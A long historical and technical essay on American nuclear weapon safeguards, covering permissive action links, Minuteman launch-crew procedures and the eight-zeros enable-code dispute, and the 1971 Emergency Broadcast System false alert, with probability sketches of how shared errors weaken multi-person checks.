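A lock protects only against people who lack the code, so the rules on codes matter as much as the device. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American custodian beside the weapon. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been without the lock, and the lock would still stop the ally's pilots from using it.

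The weapons could not all share one code, because technicians who opened one for maintenance might learn the code. The textbook chapter describes group codes for small batches of weapons, which created another problem. A president who wants to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in one country, needs one message that translates into many separate codes, but a technician who knows the code for one bomb must not be able to work out the master code from it.

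The chapter states that American systems now solve this with public-key cryptography, in which knowing one key of a pair does not reveal the other. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, found no sign of this method in the locks and thought its use there unlikely, because no known public-key system is secure with keys of six or twelve digits. Both could be right if the cryptography protects the codes on their way to the weapon and not the lock itself. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who worked only from public material, presented most of his account of the technology as hypothesis.

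He also reported that air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. Planners had to choose between keeping the codes in a few places, which an enemy could destroy, and spreading them widely, which would weaken control. They gave survival high priority.

### A slow rollout

The United States had roughly three thousand nuclear weapons in Europe in early 1961, and few had locks, according to the magazine article excerpted in Isegoria's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’*. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none when the Cuban missile crisis began. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The government gave the lock project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to a listing in President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. But installation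 continued long after August 1964, when Wiesner had estimated it would be finished.

The most serious test came in the summer of 1974, when a coup in Cyprus and a Turkish invasion brought Greece and Turkey close to war. Both were NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. The defense secretary reportedly learned then that many American tactical weapons still had no coded locks, and that some local commanders wanted them. Bellovin describes an apparent standoff over the weapons between the army and the air force of one of the two countries, but does not say which. These accounts are brief and were written decades later, so the details are uncertain. The danger was the one Holifield had described in 1962, and twelve years after Kennedy's order the United States still relied on guards to protect against it.

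Full coverage reportedly took two more years. In 1981 about half the locks in Europe were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap. The two dates are compatible if the weapons protected last, or those hardest to convert, got the simplest locks.

Forces based in the United States got coded switches later, in the early 1970s. Schlosser reports in *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True* that the Air Force took the switches on its missiles and bombers as an insult. It reportedly made the Minuteman code worthless by using the same one everywhere, though it now denies this.

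### Did the locks cost readiness?

Agnew answered officers who feared that the code might not arrive, "You're not supposed to go unless you get the code." Wiesner argued more carefully that any headquarters that could send an order to fire could send a number with it, so a force that already needed an order would not depend on anything new. He also reported general agreement that the equipment would not make the weapons themselves less reliable.

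Lemnitzer was unconvinced. He told the committee that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, and that American troops might find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He warned that a device rushed into service could leave the United States "disarmed in effect." Holifield shared the worry about communications because his inspectors had found one base relying on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

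The disagreement is over whether a unit cut off from its superiors should be able to fire. Under Agnew's assumption it should not, so the lock removes no option the unit should have. If commanders hold advance authority, as some did when Kennedy took office, the lock removes a real option. Kennedy's government had reason to remove it. According to the commentary in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, one purpose of the locks was to keep front-line commanders from firing on their own if a stronger conventional force overran them. Commanders in Europe already had orders not to fire without specific authority, and the locks physically enforced those orders.

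Coded locks also improved readiness by letting commanders disperse their weapons, which made them harder to destroy in one attack. Major General John Stevenson of the Air Force told Agnew that without the locks he had to keep weapons under lock and key, but with them he could spread his forces out and not worry that somebody would use a weapon. Bellovin credits this advantage with eventually winning over the generals. The Joint Chiefs had been wrong to rule out a device that improved both safety and readiness, at least for tactical weapons near the front.

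Later history does not prove that a locked weapon would have been ready in time, because no president has ordered a nuclear strike since the locks came into service, and the results of the tests in which crews must operate them are secret. The armed forces have kept the locks for sixty years, though, and later models cut the delay by letting pilots enter the code in flight. Wiesner had also pointed out that headquarters could suspend the restriction in an emergency by releasing the codes to the custodians in the field. That would restore both the old readiness and the old danger at the point in a crisis when unauthorized use is most likely.

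### Pakistan, India and China

Public evidence about coded locks in these three countries is far weaker than the evidence for the United States. Agnew recounted in 2005 that a Pakistani brigadier had told him at a meeting that control was good because "we keep our warheads separate from our missiles." The remark is secondhand, and the officer had a reason to sound reassuring. It is plausible, because storing parts separately is a standard way to delay unauthorized use, but it does not establish whether the warheads had coded locks.

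Storing warheads apart from missiles did not reassure Agnew. He said that a warhead on its own fits into a pickup truck, and that he would rather have had it on the missile, which was too short-ranged to reach the United States. An Indian planner would see that differently. Separate storage makes a hasty launch harder but theft easier. A coded lock guards against both dangers, though Agnew admitted that people with enough time and access could get around any device.

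He gave no information about Indian equipment, but he worried that the leaders of both countries had a bomb on paper while "some sergeant" had it in fact. The National Security Archive cites India's accidental firing of a supersonic missile into Pakistan in March 2022 as a sign of how such a mistake could start a wider war. The incident did not involve nuclear weapons, and a lock on a warhead would not have prevented it because the failure was in the launch.

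The evidence on China is slightly better, and its interest in permissive action links is reasonably well attested. Agnew, who visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s, said that his Chinese contacts were interested in the devices and that he had urged Washington to help. Bellovin adds, in a single line without a source, that China asked for the technology in the 1990s. Neither reports what China eventually installed.

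The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971 but was more reluctant to share it with India and Pakistan. Agnew asked Linton Brooks, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, why it could not help them, and Brooks replied that the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this absurd, because neither country had signed. But the United States had, and the treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. It recognizes as nuclear powers only states that tested before 1967, which includes China but not India or Pakistan, so Brooks's answer had a basis in the text. Agnew had the better argument on safety, since both countries already had the bomb and locks would not help them get it. But outside help with locks could make their leaders more willing to move weapons out of storage, just as locks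 persuaded American generals to disperse theirs.

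## How Minuteman crews consent to a launch

The Air Force has kept Minuteman intercontinental missiles in underground silos since 1962. For about the first fifteen years, the crews had everything they needed to launch inside their own posts, and the main protection against a rogue officer was that he needed several other people to act with him. The Air Force then began requiring a code from outside the posts, but it still requires separate crews to agree.

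### Five centers and fifty missiles

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centers. Each center is a capsule as deep as 80 feet underground, where two officers, a commander and a deputy, look after a flight of ten missiles. Buried cables connect the centers with the silos, so a crew can send commands to any missile in the squadron. The United States has up to 400 of these missiles on alert, in three wings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deep underground, missileers watch over America's nuclear weapons*.

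Crews can also monitor one another, because each launch control center now receives status reports from all 50 silos. University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016) dates this ability to a refit in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before then, a crew could see only its own flight and would have had more trouble noticing what another crew was doing.

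When a new crew arrives, the guard upstairs gives the officers on duty a code that confirms his identity and that nobody is forcing him to let people in. They then unlock the door to the elevator. The officers examine the seals on the launch and enable panels with a viewer that exposes counterfeits. The arriving crew checks the contents of a small red steel box, which holds the launch keys and the sealed codes for checking orders, and closes it with two combination locks. Each officer knows only one combination, so neither can open the box alone.

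These routines work only if crews follow them. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, later became a prominent critic of American nuclear procedures. In a letter published as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), he hinted that a departing crew had once taken the launch authorization codes out of the capsule and sent them back down under the cover of the next crew's dinner. He gave no date or place.

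### From the message to the key turn

A launch order reaches the capsule as an emergency action message, spoken over a loudspeaker or printed out. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) describes how the officers copy a spoken message onto a template and check that every part is present and valid for that type of message. If part of it is garbled, they can get a repeat from another source, such as another launch center. Both officers must then compare the order with sealed codes to confirm that it is genuine.

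It does not matter how the message arrives. An old saying among the crews is that if the cook brought down an order with lunch, they would act on it as long as it was complete and passed the check. Accepting an order through any surviving channel makes a valid one more likely to reach them, but it also means that preventing an unauthorized launch depends heavily on the codes.

The officers next take the keys from the red box. They presumably have to open it before they finish verifying the launch order, because it also holds the sealed codes needed for the check. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, however, describes them verifying the message before opening the box.

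At this point the missiles will not respond to a launch command until the crew enables them. An Air Force officer quoted by Wiese compares this step to cocking a pistol. Since 1977, enabling has required a code that arrives with the launch order, which the crew enters before sending the command. The Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers*, a 1988 report from a launch capsule, described the code as sixteen digits long and held only by the president or his successors.

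Blair contradicted that last point in his 2008 letter. He wrote that military commands hold all the codes that authenticate orders and unlock missiles, and that they distribute them widely so that an attack on the top headquarters cannot prevent a launch. He added that the president's codes are neither necessary nor sufficient to enable a missile. Wiese's article, which names the National Security Agency and Strategic Command as the suppliers of the codes, fits Blair's account better than the newspaper's version does. If Blair is right, the enable code stops a missile crew from launching by itself, but it does not physically stop a senior commander who holds the codes from ordering a launch without the president.

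Teams at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota change the launch codes every year, a job that can take 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*.

Once the missiles are enabled, the officers strap themselves into their chairs, in case a nuclear explosion shakes the capsule, and count down together. In the older capsules the two switches were 12 feet apart, so that one person could not turn both. Each officer had to hold his spring-loaded switch in position. When the commander let go, his switch sprang back to a position that showed somebody had used it.

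Present consoles prevent one person from launching alone by requiring more than two hands, rather than by placing the controls far apart. The crew must turn one key and three switches at the same time. The commander turns the key and one switch, and the deputy turns the other two switches. A reporter and a photographer from The Christian Science Monitor who tried this in a trainer failed to turn them together and had to repeat it. The photographer realized afterward that concentrating on precision had left little room to think about what was at stake.

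The Air Force deliberately has Minuteman crews practice until their responses are automatic. When crews receive a launch order, they do not learn what their missiles are aimed at.

The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), by a committee of scientists and officials chaired by James Fletcher, recommended a simple barrier to block the two officers' view of each other during a launch, presumably so that neither could threaten or prompt the other. Crews today instead use eye contact to time their key turns.

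Turning the keys and switches sends a launch vote, which can apply to any number of the squadron's missiles. Once a missile has received enough votes, gas generators force the silo door open and the missile launches, unless its stored instructions include a delay, which can be up to nine hours, 50 minutes and 50 seconds. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* puts the whole sequence for the earlier Minuteman II at less than five minutes.

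### A second crew, and a crew that can refuse

A missile normally needs launch votes from two different centers, so one crew cannot supply both. 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a caption to a photograph of a simulated launch, calls these "two different launch votes". Two officers conspiring in one capsule would still need a second pair, miles away, to vote as well.

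Any center can also try to block a launch with an inhibit command, which cancels another center's vote. In the capsules of the late 1960s, the inhibit switch was on the same panel as the launch switch, under a plastic cover. As a safety measure, the rules required crews to normally leave the cover open so that they could reach the switch at once.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required at least two centers to monitor each silo and be able to inhibit its missile. A crew that saw signs of an enable or launch command but had not authenticated an order had to begin inhibiting immediately. If one center could launch a missile and no other could monitor and inhibit it, somebody had to go to the silo and lock a safety switch by hand.

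Every day, crews tested the inhibit function with the real inhibit code, because the Air Force wanted to be certain it worked. They tested the enable function with a substitute code, which moved the decoder in the missile to just short of the armed position. If the substitute code armed the decoder, the missile's guidance system shut down, which prevented a launch.

One crew can object to another crew's unauthorized vote, but it cannot veto an authorized launch by the whole squadron. According to Wiese, several centers together can override one that tries to inhibit a proper order. The same rule applies to an officer who refuses out of conscience and a saboteur who wants to disarm the squadron.

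### When a single vote is enough

If an attack destroyed four of a squadron's five launch centers, a two-vote rule could leave the last crew with a valid order and 50 working missiles it could not fire. Minuteman therefore has an exception, which Blair described in his 2008 letter. A single center's vote can launch up to all 50 missiles if no other center survives or if the other crews do not inhibit the vote.

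The exception depends on a timer. The 1996 rules required it to run long enough for other centers to recognize and inhibit a single launch command while more than one center was operating. The minimum was 30 minutes for one version of the Minuteman ground equipment and six hours for another. If the timer expired without an inhibit command, the system could act on the single command as though no other crew remained to inhibit it.

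That inference is reasonable after a nuclear attack, but silence can have other causes. Blair listed error, confusion, negligence and sabotage, and added that crews might be unsure whether an order was valid. A crew in doubt might well neither vote nor inhibit the launch. Under the single-vote rule, doing nothing lets another crew's vote stand.

The Air Force removed this capability when a squadron dropped to one working center in peacetime. The 1996 rules required the crew to erase the launch codes from the capsule, leaving only the inhibit code in the launch panel. Both officers also had to stay awake. A two-person team controlled the coded launch panels at the support base. The crew could keep or receive launch codes only at higher states of alert.

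If the Air Force restored a lone center's ability to launch, the rules required a second crew in the capsule. Both crews had to authenticate the order before anyone enabled or launched a missile, and at least two of the four officers had to be awake at all times. This restored the number of people in the decision, but four officers in one room hear the same loudspeaker and can persuade or threaten one another more easily than two crews miles apart can.

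### Launch from an aircraft

An attack could destroy all five of a squadron's launch control centers. The Airborne Launch Control System lets officers aboard a Navy E-6B Mercury aircraft send launch commands to the silos by radio. An aircraft can also supply the second vote for a crew on the ground. The 625th Strategic Operations Squadron is the only Air Force unit trained to operate the system.

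Ground crews normally keep the aircraft locked out. A silo accepts its commands only if a ground crew allows access, or if the silo has lost communication with the launch centers and a hold-off timer has run out. The 1996 rules forbade crews to let the timer run out without authorization. If no launch center could block access by aircraft and nobody had authorized it, the silo had to be made safe by hand.

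The aircraft protects the "always" requirement against disloyal crews as well as enemy warheads. Wiese quotes an officer who said the missiles could accept commands from the aircraft even if every crew in the missile field had been compromised. The ground crews' votes are also less decisive than they look, because the crews cannot permanently prevent a launch that higher commanders can order by another route. According to University of Arkansas Press, the airborne officers receive no status reports from the silos and coordinate with the ground crews by radio, so they have less information than the crews they would replace.

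The military tested this path in September 2026 at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Operators aboard an E-6B sent test commands to silos that engineers had isolated in a small, separate squadron, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*. The test covered everything from daily operation to the signal that would ignite the first stage, but no missile flew. The Air Force runs such tests about twice a year. An exercise at Minot in June 2026 focused on crews and communications.

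Live tests cover what the simulation leaves out. DVIDS's *GT 254* describes one on November 5, 2025, in which the 625th used an E-6B to launch an unarmed Minuteman III from California. Its reentry vehicle traveled about 4,200 miles to a test range in the Marshall Islands. Both kinds of test are scheduled and crews prepare for them, so the tests are better evidence that the equipment works than that it would work during an attack.

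The Air Force took strict precautions during simulated launches in case a test command reached a real missile. Under the 1996 edition of its safety rules, technicians disconnected the first-stage ignition cable, removed the guidance battery and isolated the test silos from the command cables. Two people who had not done that work then inspected it. After the aircraft sent its first enable command, testers had to check every silo in the Air Force command that had the same weapon system. If any silo outside the test had received a test command, the exercise stopped until they found out why.

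### Why five crews are not five independent checks

The strength of the two-vote rule depends on how far the crews' errors are independent. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that in some confusing situation each of the five crews has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly sending a launch vote, and that one crew's mistake has no bearing on another's. There are ten ways to choose two crews from five, so the chance of at least two wrong votes is about

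10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000.

If one vote were always enough, the chance of a wrong launch would be about 1 in 200. Requiring a second vote makes it roughly 500 times less likely.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that leads several crews to vote wrongly together. This is a tenth as likely as a mistake by any one crew but ten times as likely as two independent mistakes, so it accounts for about 91 percent of the total risk. The table shows how the chance of a wrong launch, per 100,000 such situations, changes when one assumption changes at a time.

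| Illustrative case | Independent errors | Shared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote needed | 499 | 10 | 509 |
| Two votes needed | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Two votes, each crew half as likely to err | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |
| Three votes needed | 0.001 | 10 | about 10 |
| Two votes, shared error half as likely | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Adding a third vote hardly helps, and neither does making each crew more careful. Halving the shared error removes almost half the risk.

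The inhibit command has the same weakness. Suppose one crew has wrongly voted to launch, which happens in about 5 of every 1,000 such situations, and each of the other four has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to inhibit the vote in time. If those failures are independent, all four crews fail 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of a launch on a single vote is 5 in 10 million. If a broken link or a shared doubt keeps all four from inhibiting the vote 1 time in 100, the chance is a hundred times higher, at 5 in 100,000.

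A false order that passed every check could mislead all five crews in the same way. They would receive the same message, test it in the same way and follow the same checklist, with almost no other information about the outside world. Their agreement would therefore add nothing to the evidence that the president had given the order. The crews' votes give much better protection against a deranged officer, a conspiracy in one capsule, or a crew that misreads a message the others have read correctly.

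The Fletcher committee recognized part of this problem in 1961. It recommended a system that would keep every missile disabled until enable orders arrived over the primary alert system, the direct voice line from headquarters. The system was to be independent of the network that carried launch commands, so that a fault in that network alone could not fire a missile. The committee also asked for more realistic estimates of failure probability and for study of effects such as cross talk, in which a signal on one line disturbs another. It wanted the Air Force to investigate how much extra people, including people in different places, would improve safety.

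Voting also cannot correct a fault in the silo itself. Blair (2015) quotes a 1962 Minuteman checklist on an alarm in the silo's launch equipment. According to the checklist, the alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met, and that "a single error or additional malfunction could initiate a countdown sequence." The crew was to start calibrating the missile, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and 40 minutes. According to Blair, during several scares the Air Force also parked a truck on the silo door, hoping that it would fall in and crush the missile if the door opened.

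### The eight zeros

An enable code kept outside the capsules adds protection even if the crews do not act independently. People have long disputed whether the Minuteman force had this protection before 1977.

Blair made his claim in a 2004 column, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. He wrote that Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had told him the month before that he, McNamara, had personally seen that special locks were installed on Minuteman. Blair replied that the locks existed but everyone knew the combination, because Strategic Air Command had set it to eight zeros. Under the launch checklist, crews had to check that nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero. By Blair's account, McNamara was shocked and asked who had authorized it.

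Blair had seen the panels himself. According to a National Park Service biography, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was a launch control officer for ten Minuteman II missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more.

Press reports about the zeros led the House Armed Services Committee to ask the Air Force for an explanation. The Air Force replied in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Foreign Policy first reported the reply, and Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* repeated it. Blair answered in 2015 with passages from the Air Force's own technical manuals.

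A Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 showed an enable panel with eight thumbwheels and specified that under normal conditions they "will be set at 00000000". Its launch checklist had a step for a crew member to move the enable switch but none for dialing in a code. A manual revised in March 1978 gave the wheels a different normal setting and added a step for inserting an unlock code before moving the switch. Blair stated that this was the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals that went back to 1962.

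Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977 describes a program called Rivet Save, which required two changes to the launch centers. The command first had to remove the enable code from each center, ending its "independent launch capability." It would then install a panel that could enable the missiles only with an unlock code sent to the crew in the emergency action message.

Strategic Air Command's own historian thus confirms the main point, that the crews had the enable code with them until Rivet Save. The denial to Congress does not rebut this. The manuals alone are weaker evidence, because the 1973 manual covers Minuteman II and the 1978 manual covers Minuteman III, so some of the differences between them could reflect different equipment. Together with the history, they make a strong case that the crew's wheels were set to zero and stayed there during a launch.

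It is less certain that eight zeros were "the code." According to the 1973 manual, as Blair quotes it, turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. The zeros may therefore have been a panel setting that let a different stored number pass. In that case, no missile received eight zeros as its code, and the Air Force's sentence could be literally true but still give Congress the wrong impression. The distinction matters little for safety, because the crews knew the setting and the panel supplied everything else.

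Blair's testimony and the 1973 manual are evidence of the zeros only for the early 1970s. Popular versions of the story often run from 1962 to 1977 and present the zeros as defiance of President Kennedy's order on coded locks, but that order did not cover Minuteman. The first Minuteman centers also had no thumbwheels to set to zero. They had a row of ten toggle switches, and each silo stayed safe as long as it received a tone from the center. The crew enabled a missile by removing the tone.

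Blair's explanation, that the command worried more about locks delaying a wartime launch than about unauthorized launches, is plausible, but none of the documents he quotes states this motive. *The secret code is 00000000*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, calls the zeros unsurprising and argues that coded locks were meant to protect weapons from physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. That is too narrow, since Kennedy's science adviser had listed disturbed individuals and unauthorized American use among the dangers, and the Fletcher committee had been concerned about the launch officers themselves.

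### Letting one officer sleep

The 2004 column left the impression that warnings about terrorism helped bring the change. Blair had lobbied the Air Force after leaving it, and his 1977 article with Garry Brewer urged it to activate the locks. In 2015 he instead attributed the change to Strategic Air Command's desire to save money on crews, an explanation the command's history supports.

Under the older rules, both officers in the capsule had to stay awake, so each site needed a second crew to relieve them. Craig Manson, a former missileer quoted in the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, recalled a draining schedule of eight hours below, when he was not supposed to sleep, eight hours upstairs, and another eight below. According to the specialist website Nuclear Companion, the Rivet Save program cut the number of crew members by a third and shortened the tour from 36 to 24 hours. At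 Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, single 24-hour shifts began in July 1977.

One officer could now rest while the other kept watch. The two-person rule requires each officer to be able to detect a wrong act by the other, which a sleeping officer cannot do, so the command removed the enable code to compensate. The officer who stayed awake could not open the red box, enable a missile or send a vote alone. In Blair's view, crews had been breaking the rules by sleeping on duty all along, so the program made an existing habit both legal and safer.

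The 1996 rules allowed one officer at a time to sleep but listed situations in which both had to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act. They included:

- an unlocked box with the authenticators inside;
- codes that might have been compromised, or a damaged seal on a critical panel;
- an open blast door;
- operation by a single launch center;
- the presence of anyone but the crew, apart from certain senior commanders under strict conditions.

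In most of these cases, an officer awake alone or an intruder might get closer to something the locks and codes would otherwise protect. Officers still sleep in the capsules, and the one that The Christian Science Monitor visited in Nebraska had a bed, where the deputy claimed to sleep soundly.

Blair still objected in 2008 that relaxing a basic safety rule to save money was poor judgment. He added that the officer on watch often fell asleep too, and that crews might pull the circuit breakers on their alarms to rest better. The enable code protects fairly well against one awake officer acting alone. It does less to help the inhibit command, which works only if someone in another capsule is awake to notice an unauthorized vote and respond before the timer runs out.

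## Sealed authentication codes and the false alert of 1971

Minuteman crews accept a launch order through any channel, as long as it is complete and its codes match the sealed copies in their red box. A match is strong evidence that whoever composed the message had the current codes, but it does not establish that the sender meant to transmit it, the president had ordered it, the warning behind it was true, or the decision was wise. On February 20, 1971, an American warning center mistakenly sent broadcasters notice of a national emergency with the correct code word.

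### The president's card and the crew's codes

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes how officers in the Pentagon's war room listen while the president confers with advisers and begin preparing a launch order as the conversation develops. Once the president chooses an option, they take a few seconds to challenge him for the code on his card, which officials call the biscuit or the Gold Code. They then send an order containing the war plan, the starting time, an unlock code for the weapons, and a Sealed Authentication Code for the crews to match.

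Crews assume that the president gave an order if its codes match theirs. But according to Blair, the military holds all the codes an order contains, so a crew could not tell the president's order from one a command center sent without him.

Blair based a complaint on this in his 2008 letter. He wrote that because presidents had long given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a lawful-looking launch order might have come from a military commander in many wartime scenarios. He added that at least one launch officer had ended his career by raising the question. The government withdrew much of this advance authority at the end of the Cold War.

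The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that two senior officials check any order for the first use of nuclear weapons. The defense secretary, who currently confirms nothing, would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair thought this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because it would guard against intruders faking a presidential command. He doubted that the legal review would be more than a formality unless lawyers drew up firm guidelines beforehand, and he considered it debatable whether Congress could impose the change. Because the proposal covers only first use, it would not help a president who had minutes to respond to a false warning of attack.

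### Guarding the codes

According to Wiese's article on the Minuteman force, the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the force's codes. The U.S. Air Force's 1996 missile safety rules describe in detail how to handle code material in the field, but they do not cover who makes the sealed authenticators.

Both officers in a capsule must check an order against the sealed codes before either acts on it. A two-person team also installs the seals on the code equipment. If a seal is broken or doubtful, two people must keep the item under constant watch until somebody restores or replaces the seal, and the unit must investigate.

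Some rules guard against two people conspiring. No courier or installation team may have access at one time to a combination of codes and decoding devices that would reveal what is needed to launch a weapon. Anyone who has seen the current codes needs an escort to enter a launch center or silo that contains them. Before technicians prepare a squadron's code materials, the missile wing's computer must verify a check figure calculated by a separate computer at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska.

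The rules also separate test codes from real ones. For simulated launches, technicians replaced most operational codes at the test sites with test codes. They generated these from excluded blocks, presumably so that no test code could match an operational one. They also had to keep tapes and devices containing test codes clearly distinguishable from operational ones. The center that alerted American broadcasters had no adequate separation of this kind in 1971.

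### The wrong tape

The Emergency Broadcast System, set up in 1963, was meant to warn the public of an attack and put the president on the air within about five minutes. Only the White House could order its use. The Army civil defense office's warning center in Colorado Springs could take over the teletype circuits of the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) and print a message in newsrooms across the country. About 2,800 stations were authorized to stay on the air in an emergency. The rest had to shut down so that listeners would turn to those stations.

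Every three months, each station received a sealed envelope that listed two code words for each of the next 90 days, one to start an emergency and one to end it.

The center tested the circuit on Saturday mornings at about 9:30 Eastern time. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1971) reported that on February 20 W. S. Eberhart, a civilian operator who had worked there for 15 years, put a tape for a real alert into his transmitter instead of the test tape. The message said that the president had directed an emergency notification and that normal broadcasting was to stop immediately. It included the word "hatefulness", the correct starting word for that day.

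Flawn Williams, who was working at Channel 44, a small Chicago television station, recalled opening the red envelope with shaking hands and finding that the word matched. Nobody on duty had been taught what to do next. The alert called for a standard announcement called Message One, but the station's emergency folder held only Message Two, a more serious attack warning. The staff played part of their usual sign-off recording and shut down the transmitter without telling viewers why.

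Chicago's designated emergency station, WGN, followed the procedure correctly. Its staff checked the code word in master control, checked it again with an engineer at the transmitter, and then broadcast the notice. The second check could not catch the error because both people compared the same false message with the same genuine list of code words.

### Forty minutes to cancel

The center soon realized its mistake, but a valid cancellation needed the day's second word, "impish". According to *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017), employees could not find the word, and six attempts to cancel failed. The main events, in Eastern time, come from WGN's log and Williams's account.

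| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:33 | The warning center sends the alert |
| 9:36 | The message finishes printing at WGN |
| 9:38 and 9:40 | WGN checks the code word twice |
| 9:44 | WGN starts its emergency broadcast |
| 9:46 | UPI tells customers that the alert was an error, and WGN stops |
| 9:50 | AP reports that the center used the wrong tape; the center sends a cancellation with no code word |
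| 9:59 | The center sends a cancellation with the starting word, "hatefulness" |
| 10:13 | The center sends a cancellation with "impish" |

Channel 44 went back on the air after the first cancellation. A few minutes later, the staff noticed that neither AP's explanation nor the center's cancellation had included the correct code word. When another message arrived with the wrong code word, they began to suspect that an enemy had taken over the news wires, but they stayed on the air. Requiring a code for cancellations made sense, since an attacker would benefit from a forged all-clear. But stations that checked the codes had an authenticated false alert and an unauthenticated correction, and a strict reading of the rules favored the alert.

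Published figures for how long the confusion lasted vary with what the writer counted. Time magazine put it at 37 minutes, which fits the interval between the end of the message at WGN and the valid cancellation. The interval from the start of transmission was 40 minutes. Hoffbeck (2020) gives 18 minutes for radio listeners in North Dakota, which would mean their confusion ended at about the time of AP's explanation.

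Canceling a mistaken launch order would be much harder. Blair wrote that Strategic Command could quickly send an order to terminate a launch, but it would almost certainly arrive too late.

### Why most stations did not obey

According to a subheading in Blakemore's article, every station in the country was interrupted, but contemporary reporting contradicts this. *Broadcasting* checked stations around the country and found that most had held off until they could confirm the alert. *Time* wrote that "scores" had broadcast the emergency. Williams estimated that fewer than 10 percent of stations left the air and that fewer than half even checked whether the message was authentic, but he gave no source for either figure. The 10 percent figure also somewhat understates compliance, because authorized stations were not required to shut down. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sent every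 station a questionnaire asking what it had done, and the replies would be a better basis for a count.

Stations that doubted the alert relied mainly on other evidence. The message had come at the usual test time. New York's WNBC noticed that alarm bells meant to accompany a real alert had stayed silent, and WABC noticed that its network was not sending emergency reports. Major stations in Washington had received nothing over their direct line to the White House. WOR in New York found the message incomplete, though its executives said they might have switched to emergency programming if the message had arrived during something like the Cuban missile crisis. In Connecticut, WTIC staff checked and found that the alert was an error, according to the WTIC Alumni Site.

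Many stations checked whether the key station in their area had gone into emergency operation, and took normal programming as a sign that the alert was false. This was weak evidence, because key stations in New York were broadcasting normally while they made inquiries. If every station waits for another to act first, all of them will continue normal programming even when an alert is real. The White House line was better evidence because it did not depend on the warning center or on other broadcasters.

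A rough calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much the timing mattered. The center had run tests on Saturdays and Sundays for about ten years, or roughly 1,000 tests, and this was the one known case of a real tape going out. Suppose, then, that the chance of a wrong tape in any test is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a president orders a genuine alert once in 50 years, at a random moment. The chance that it falls in a particular ten-minute test period is

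10 ÷ (50 × 525,600) = about 1 in 2.6 million.

A real-alert message at test time would then be about 2,600 times more likely to be a mistake than a genuine order. The code word does not change these odds, because the tape sent by mistake contained the correct code word.

Williams and his colleagues had thought of an objection to this reasoning, which was that an enemy might attack at test time because everybody would assume a mistake. Suppose that half of all genuine alerts would come during one of the year's 104 tests for this reason. The chance of a genuine alert in any one test is then

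1/50 × 1/2 ÷ 104 = about 1 in 10,000,

and the chance that the message is real rises to about 9 percent. That is far too high to ignore, but it also justifies a telephone call before shutting down a station. The stations that stayed on the air while they checked had the best response. Those that never noticed the message, or dismissed it without a call, were lucky that it was false.

Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, thought the tests had become so routine that stations no longer gave alerts the attention they needed. The "always" half of the system had failed, since a real warning that morning would have reached few people quickly.

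### A second channel

The center's chief moved the real-alert tape into a desk drawer. According to Hoffbeck, the tape had been right next to the test tape, and the drawer was five feet from the transmitter. Within a week, the FCC also authorized AP and UPI to hold emergency messages until they had confirmed them with government officials. Previously, the wire services had passed them on automatically.

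The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *EBS Activation and Termination Procedures*, from the papers of Ford's press secretary, describes the more elaborate system of the mid-1970s. Before sending an alert or a cancellation, the operator ran a separate tape that reminded him to check that he had the right one. While the message was printing, the originating center confirmed it with AP and UPI over a separate telephone circuit. If the circuits failed, officials would use ordinary telephones. The caller would give a challenge word from a list in a white envelope, and the person who answered would give the matching reply, so each could verify the other.

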